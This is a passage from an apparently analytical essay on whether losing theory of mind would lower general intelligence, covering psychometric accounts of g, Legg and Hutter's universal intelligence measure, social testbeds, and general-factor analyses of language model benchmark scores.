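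This resembles Leslie's distinction between the theory-of-mind mechanism and the selection processor. In healthy adults, theory of mind seems to overlap little with executive functions. Di Tella and colleagues used four executive tests, and none correlated significantly with theory of mind by their criterion, although the strongest correlation was 0.26 in size. Isaksson and colleagues found no link between theory of mind and a planning task after adjusting for age and sex. Studies of children find links with executive functions more often. A weak correlation in adults also doesn't rule out a shared process, because a process that works well enough in everyone could produce little correlation.

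The fourth account is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. It needs no common cause, because abilities that start out unrelated become correlated by helping each other to grow. A child with a bigger vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out more words from context. In van der Maas's equations, each ability eventually settles at

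xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the level that ability *i* would reach without help, xⱼ is the level of another ability *j*, and Mᵢⱼ is how much *j* helps *i*. The sum covers all the other abilities.

Suppose there are six abilities, each would reach 1 without help from the others, and every M is 0.1. Each ability then settles at x = 2, the solution to x = 1 + 5 × 0.1x. If a child never develops one of the six, each remaining ability is boosted by only four others, so x = 1 + 4 × 0.1x, which gives about 1.67. Every remaining ability therefore ends up a sixth lower than it would have been, even those that seem unrelated to the missing one.

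### What each account predicts

The mutualism equation on its own implies that losing an ability in adulthood lowers the others, because their levels depend on its continued support. If one of the six abilities is removed at age fifty, the other five sink from 2 towards 1.67, the level they would have reached if it had never developed. Mutualism predicts that late removal is harmless only with the added assumption that abilities keep what they have gained once they have finished growing.

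| Account of *g* | If theory of mind never develops | If an adult loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | *g* stays the same | *g* stays the same |
| Formative index | The index falls if it includes social tests | The index falls if it includes social tests |
| Process overlap | Little change if only social processes are missing, wide losses if general ones are | The same |
| Mutualism | Other abilities grow less, so *g* scores are lower | No change if abilities keep their gains, gradual decline if they need continued help |

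Evidence from brain damage is mainly relevant to the last column. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, compared models of intelligence with the effects of damage to a limited area of the brain. Such damage tends to impair some abilities but not others, which they count as evidence against mutualism. That holds for the version in which abilities need continued help from one another. But if abilities keep their gains after that help stops, mutualism predicts the same local losses as a common cause does, at least in adults.

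Social deficits that remain after adjustment for fluid intelligence also have more than one possible explanation. The patients might have a lower *g* and a separate injury to theory of mind, or might have lost some general processes and some social ones. These patients are evidence mainly against the view that a social deficit is always just a loss of *g*.

The accounts disagree mainly about the first column, for which there is much less evidence. Under a common cause, a child without theory of mind would grow up with an ordinary *g*. Under mutualism, the child's other abilities would suffer, depending on how much theory of mind helps each of them. Herrmann's idea that children use social skills to acquire language and mathematics implies that this help is large. The normal executive functions of B.M., whose brain damage came early, suggest that theory of mind may help those functions only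 a little, though other people may have compensated for his poor theory of mind.

A better test would follow many children over several years to see whether those with better theory of mind than their IQ predicts later gain more in reasoning. Mutualism predicts that they will, whereas a common cause predicts no extra gain if the researchers measure *g* well enough at the start. Even an extra gain might not be due to mutualism, because good teachers and talkative parents may improve both theory of mind and reasoning.

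### How many exceptions a correlation allows

Suppose that *g* and theory of mind correlate at 0.5, which is a generous estimate, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People with a *g* of 2, equivalent to an IQ of 130, would then have an average theory-of-mind score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. A score of −1 is 2 points below that average, which is 2/0.87, or about 2.3, standard deviations, so about 1% of them would score below −1.

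The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. All the percentages are for people exactly two standard deviations above the mean in *g*.

| Correlation | Expected theory-of-mind score | Share scoring below −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 0.24 (eyes test and IQ) | 0.48 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.65 (*g* and Coyle's shared factor) | 1.3 | 0.1% |

One per cent is not negligible in a large population. In a city of a million adults, about 23,000 would be at least two standard deviations above the mean in *g*. With a correlation of 0.5, roughly 150 of them would be more than one standard deviation below the mean in theory of mind. Meeting a brilliant person who is bad at reading people is therefore unsurprising, and it isn't evidence against a substantial correlation.

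These exceptions are less extreme than they may sound, since about one person in six scores below −1 and most of those people would easily pass the Sally–Anne test. A score of −3 may be closer to a real absence of theory of mind, and the same calculation gives only about two people in a million with a score that low among those with a *g* of 2. This estimate is unreliable because real scores aren't quite normally distributed. In the data from Navarro and colleagues, both theory-of-mind tests had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Severe deficits may also have causes, such as a stroke, that have little to do with the ordinary differences the correlation describes.

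For the same reason, the correlation doesn't show what would happen to someone's *g* if they lost their theory of mind. Height and weight correlate at about 0.5 among adults, but a man who loses twenty kilos doesn't get shorter. But a child who goes hungry for years may end up shorter than he would have been.

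## Single-scale measures of intelligence in machines

Psychologists estimate *g* by comparing people with one another, so *g* cannot be used to measure a single machine. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that gives any agent, human or artificial, one number for its intelligence. If theory of mind matters to intelligence, an agent's score should drop when it loses theory of mind, but on this measure the drop could be too small to notice.

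### Average reward across all environments

Legg and Hutter call their measure universal intelligence. It is the reward an agent can expect, averaged over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. On each turn the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that would produce it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Σ adds up the weighted results for all computable environments.

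Alexander explains in *Extended subdomains* why a measure of intelligence across environments can't count them all equally. If it did, every agent would get the same score, roughly because for every environment that rewards a choice there is another that punishes it. Favouring simple environments avoids this, but it leaves very little weight for environments that contain other minds.

| Environment | Program length in bits | Weight | Reward with theory of mind | Reward without it |
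|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Number puzzle | 12 | 0.00024 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bargaining with an intelligent partner | 30 | 0.000000001 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The agent without theory of mind bargains very badly, but its total score is lower by less than one part in a million. Even if thirty out of a hundred environments contained other minds, those thirty would barely affect the total under these weights.

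José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe pointed out this problem in a passage that Alexander quotes. An environment containing intelligent beings is so complex that it has almost no chance of turning up at random. They thought that evolution makes such environments far more likely in practice than the weights imply, and concluded that testers must deliberately include other agents.

The problem is worse for practical versions of the measure. Nobody can calculate the full sum because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Researchers have instead proposed running the agent for a limited time in randomly generated environments, which would almost never include an intelligent opponent. The score would fall only if losing theory of mind also damaged something the agent needs for mazes and puzzles.

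Even an intelligent opponent that added only 100 bits to an environment's program would reduce the environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30. An opponent may need less code than it seems, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program could simulate simple physical laws until life evolved.

A better objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for a humanlike opponent, programs for social environments would be short, and losing theory of mind could lower an agent's score a lot. Alexander accepts that someone could contrive such a language, but he doubts that a natural one would work this way. Even so, the effect of losing theory of mind on the score depends partly on the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the agent.

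### Tests with other agents in them

If random environments rarely contain other minds, testers can supply them. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*, define social intelligence by how well agents do in environments with places, or slots, for several agents. Noughts and crosses has two slots, and their example of robot football has ten. Adapted to score a single agent π, their formula is:

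S(π) = Σ w(μ) × w(i, μ) × w(l) × R(π, i, μ, l)

R is π's expected result when it takes slot i in environment μ and a line-up l of other agents fills the remaining slots. The three weights determine how much each environment, slot and line-up counts, and the sum covers all the combinations. In football, for instance, an agent would play in every position, with and against many different players.

Losing theory of mind could lower this score considerably, but only if the tester chooses suitable games and players. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want tests in which an agent has to understand or influence the others, and in which ordinary general intelligence is not enough. Such tests are hard to arrange. When Riemer and colleagues ran games of rock, paper, scissors, the best player was a program that only counted its opponent's moves. An agent can do very well against such predictable opponents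 without theory of mind.

The other players also need to be well matched to the agent. If they are far too good or far too bad, the agent's actions make little difference, and the tester learns little from the game. Trying every combination of players would also take too long. With only ten candidates for the nine other places in robot football, there are a billion possible line-ups for each position the tested agent might play. Testers therefore have to use a sample, and another sample might give a different score.

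Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested generating the other players at random. Alexander replies that random programs are almost never intelligent, and that a method that reliably produced intelligent ones would be nearly as hard to build as artificial general intelligence. Testers could use people or existing AI systems instead, but then the score would reflect how well the agent deals with those particular players. Alexander thinks this would be unfair as a universal measure, like judging a Martian by how well it raises a human baby. But people are the right players for an engineer who wants to know how an agent without theory of mind would cope with them.

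### Playing with a copy of oneself

Alexander's own solution is to let the test run a copy of the agent. The program for an ordinary social environment has to include all the code for an intelligent partner. With access to the agent's code, the program only needs an instruction such as "play Super Breakout with a copy of yourself". Every agent then gets a partner about as sophisticated as itself, and the environment stays almost as simple as the original game.

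This works for an AI whose code the tester has. It wouldn't work for a person, because nobody can predict what a person would do in every situation the test might require. Alexander also admits he doesn't know how to pick out the social environments from the others his method allows.

Alexander answers the obvious objection that dealing with oneself isn't social by arguing that the copy can have had different experiences and so behave differently. In one of his examples, an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself that trains twice after every move, while the agent trains once. The environment takes only ten or twenty lines of code.

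Playing competitive games against a copy is still a poor way to detect a missing theory of mind. An agent that plays rock, paper, scissors against an exact copy will break even on average, whatever its abilities. Removing the agent's theory of mind also removes its opponent's, so the score stays the same. Cooperating with a copy that knows different things would be a better test. The engineering agent could work on the bridge with a copy that had not seen Monday's drawings. If it assumed that the copy knew everything it knew, the pier would end up in the wrong place.

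### The general factor in language models

There are now enough language models for researchers to compare them as psychologists compare people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, using the 19 models with complete scores. Krakauer gives the typical figure for people as 40% to 60%.

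The table sorts the benchmarks by what they mainly test.

| Subject | Krakauer's five | Haznitrama's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and science | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MATH | AIME 2025 |
| Programming and computer use | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench, SciCode, Terminal-Bench |
| Following instructions | None | IFBench |
| Using long documents | None | AA-LCR |
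| Helping a simulated user | None | τ²-Bench |
| Theory of mind | None | None |

Of the ten benchmarks, τ²-Bench comes closest to testing theory of mind, because a model may do better if it works out what the user has misunderstood. It had the second-weakest link to the general factor, though the factor still accounted for about two thirds of the differences in its scores. MMLU includes questions on psychology and ethics, but knowing about psychology is different from working out what someone believes.

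Researchers calculate a general factor only from the tests they include, so if a model lost its theory of mind but kept the same scores on those tests, its score on the factor would not change.

Adding one social test might not help. Suppose the 75% is the share of variance explained by a first component, which implies an average correlation of about 0.72 among the ten benchmarks. If an eleventh test, of theory of mind, correlated with none of them, the first component would still explain 7.5 of the 11 units of variance, or 68%, and the new test would have no weight in it. A strong general factor can therefore exist alongside an important ability that is unrelated to it.

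Haznitrama and colleagues may have found an ability that the general factor in language models doesn't capture. They gave ten models three kinds of neuropsychological test, and the combined scores correlated strongly with the models' average on standard benchmarks (0.86). But scores on matrix puzzles presented as images had almost no correlation with that average (0.09). This would be surprising, because psychologists use such puzzles to measure fluid intelligence in people. With only ten models, however, the true correlation for the matrix puzzles could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

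Theory of mind is probably somewhat related to the general factor, since larger models did better at it in the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues. Theory of mind tests would probably carry some weight in a battery that included them.

A correlation between theory of mind and other abilities across models would not show what happens when theory of mind is removed from one model, because the abilities may go together for an unrelated reason. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for model size.

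Size may not be the whole explanation. Kearns describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor in 591 models that accounted for 66% of the variance. Parameter count explained only about a quarter of the differences between models on that factor, but it is a rough measure, since models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training.

Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So among models of the same date, those that are better at one of these tasks still tend to be better at the others.

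### What the general factor leaves over

Krakauer then subtracted the general factor and found two clusters of benchmarks in what remained. The cluster he calls reasoning contains competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and the one he calls execution contains school mathematics and programming. MMLU belonged to neither. The table compares these results with the correlations after removing only the trend over time.

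| Pair of benchmarks | General factor subtracted | Only the time trend removed |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics and graduate science | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| School mathematics and programming | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| School mathematics and graduate science | −0.80 | 0.47 |

Krakauer reads the negative correlations as signs of trade-offs, in which improving at one thing makes a model worse at another. The ten correlations that remain after subtracting the factor average −0.24, but the subtraction itself produces almost exactly this result. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the average correlation about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs.

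The last column of the table gives a better idea of how the abilities are related. A model that is unusually good at school mathematics for its date also tends to be good at programming and, less reliably, at graduate science. The two clusters may well be real, since they appear in both columns, but improving at one doesn't seem to make models worse at the other.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a decline in the general factor over time. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that. Krakauer thinks this happened because companies began to build more specialised models. But the last figure comes from only four models, and he found no second component stronger than chance would produce in any of the larger groups. The tests had also become too easy for the newer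 models, which tends to lower correlations, as it does with the faux pas test.

Krakauer could not have found a social cluster because the battery included no social tests. Researchers would need several theory-of-mind tests to find out whether one exists, because a single test can't form a cluster.

### An average without an underlying ability

One can give a machine a single score without believing that it has a single general ability. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from some range of tasks. They deny that this average must reflect an underlying trait called intelligence, or that any fixed set of tasks is the right one.

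This is a useful way to think about what an agent has lost, provided that the range includes social tasks. If 5% of the tasks require theory of mind and the agent goes from solving all of those to none, the average drops by five percentage points. But it would drop by the same amount if the agent instead began to fail an equal number of mathematics tasks. Dhar and colleagues recognise that agents with very different strengths can have the same average, and give the example of one system that fails only on trivial tasks and another that fails only on the hardest.

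They therefore recommend plotting how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. A dip at the easy end could show that a system that solves hard problems fails a simple test of theory of mind, such as the Sally-Anne story. However, they also propose a formula that reduces the curve to a single number. The formula gives a system a higher generality score when its successes are less spread out across difficulty levels, so the score can change in the wrong direction.

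Suppose an agent solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond it, then loses its theory of mind and fails half the tasks below difficulty 2. The formula says its generality rises by about 13%. The formula gives sensible results only if success declines as tasks get harder, and an agent that can prove theorems but can't predict where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne test doesn't follow that pattern.

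### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it is a mistake to search for a single number to measure intelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the common picture of AI progress as a climb from narrow AI to human-level intelligence to superintelligence. That picture requires a single scale on which every mind has a place.

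Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, in which general intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to list and weight all those goals and environments. A system might score 3.56 under one model of intelligence and very differently under an equally plausible one. One possible answer is Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments, but it gives almost no weight to dealing with people, and few of us would accept such a measure of our own intelligence.

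Using humans as the standard doesn't solve the problem. People can do very little at the bottom of the sea, can't sense electric fields in water, and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we overlook these limits because the tasks we call intelligent are mostly ones we happen to be good at. They also doubt that abilities such as seeing, grasping objects, solving word puzzles and responding to emotional cues all belong to one underlying capacity.

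"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" calls intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles our own, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. AI is likely to be strange, combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. An image classifier might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which is a serious flaw in a classifier. But the mistake doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence in general, just as the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't show that people lack it.

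An AI that fails the Sally-Anne task could still be highly intelligent in other ways, and one that does very well on an IQ test could still be unable to work out what Sally believes. On this view, the question of whether an agent keeps its general intelligence after losing theory of mind has no single answer. One can only describe which goals the agent can and can't still achieve in which environments.

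Haznitrama's results give this view some support. Different parts of the same tests were hard for people and for models. In one task, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can't contain one. People made mistakes mainly because they forgot which boxes they had opened, and they did almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had such a record, but several still failed badly when the boxes appeared only as an image. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on the harder image version, and 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words.

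Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of difficulty like people's, and both were among the best performers. AI may become more humanlike in this respect as it improves, though ten models from 2025 are too few to establish a trend.

The best reply in defense of a general factor starts from Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own concession that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are weakly correlated. The measured correlations are strong in language models and weaker, but almost always positive, in people. Krakauer, who does not defend a single scale, reports that independently designed test batteries have produced *g* factors that correlate at more than 0.95, and that *g* predicts how people do at school and at work.

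If so, the choice of weights may matter much less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.72, like the ten benchmarks, the average of any ten tests would correlate at about 0.96 with the average of ten others, so two reasonable models of intelligence would rank systems in nearly the same order. If the tests correlated at only 0.15, the two averages would correlate at about 0.64, and the choice would matter a great deal.

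This is a good reply for systems like the ones tested. Most of them are similar networks that learned from similar text, which may be why their abilities rise together. AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins but can't hold a conversation, so skill at one task doesn't always indicate skill at another. An engineer who builds an AI without models of people is trying to break the usual connection between abilities. High scores in mathematics and programming would then be little evidence that the AI could work out what an absent colleague believes.
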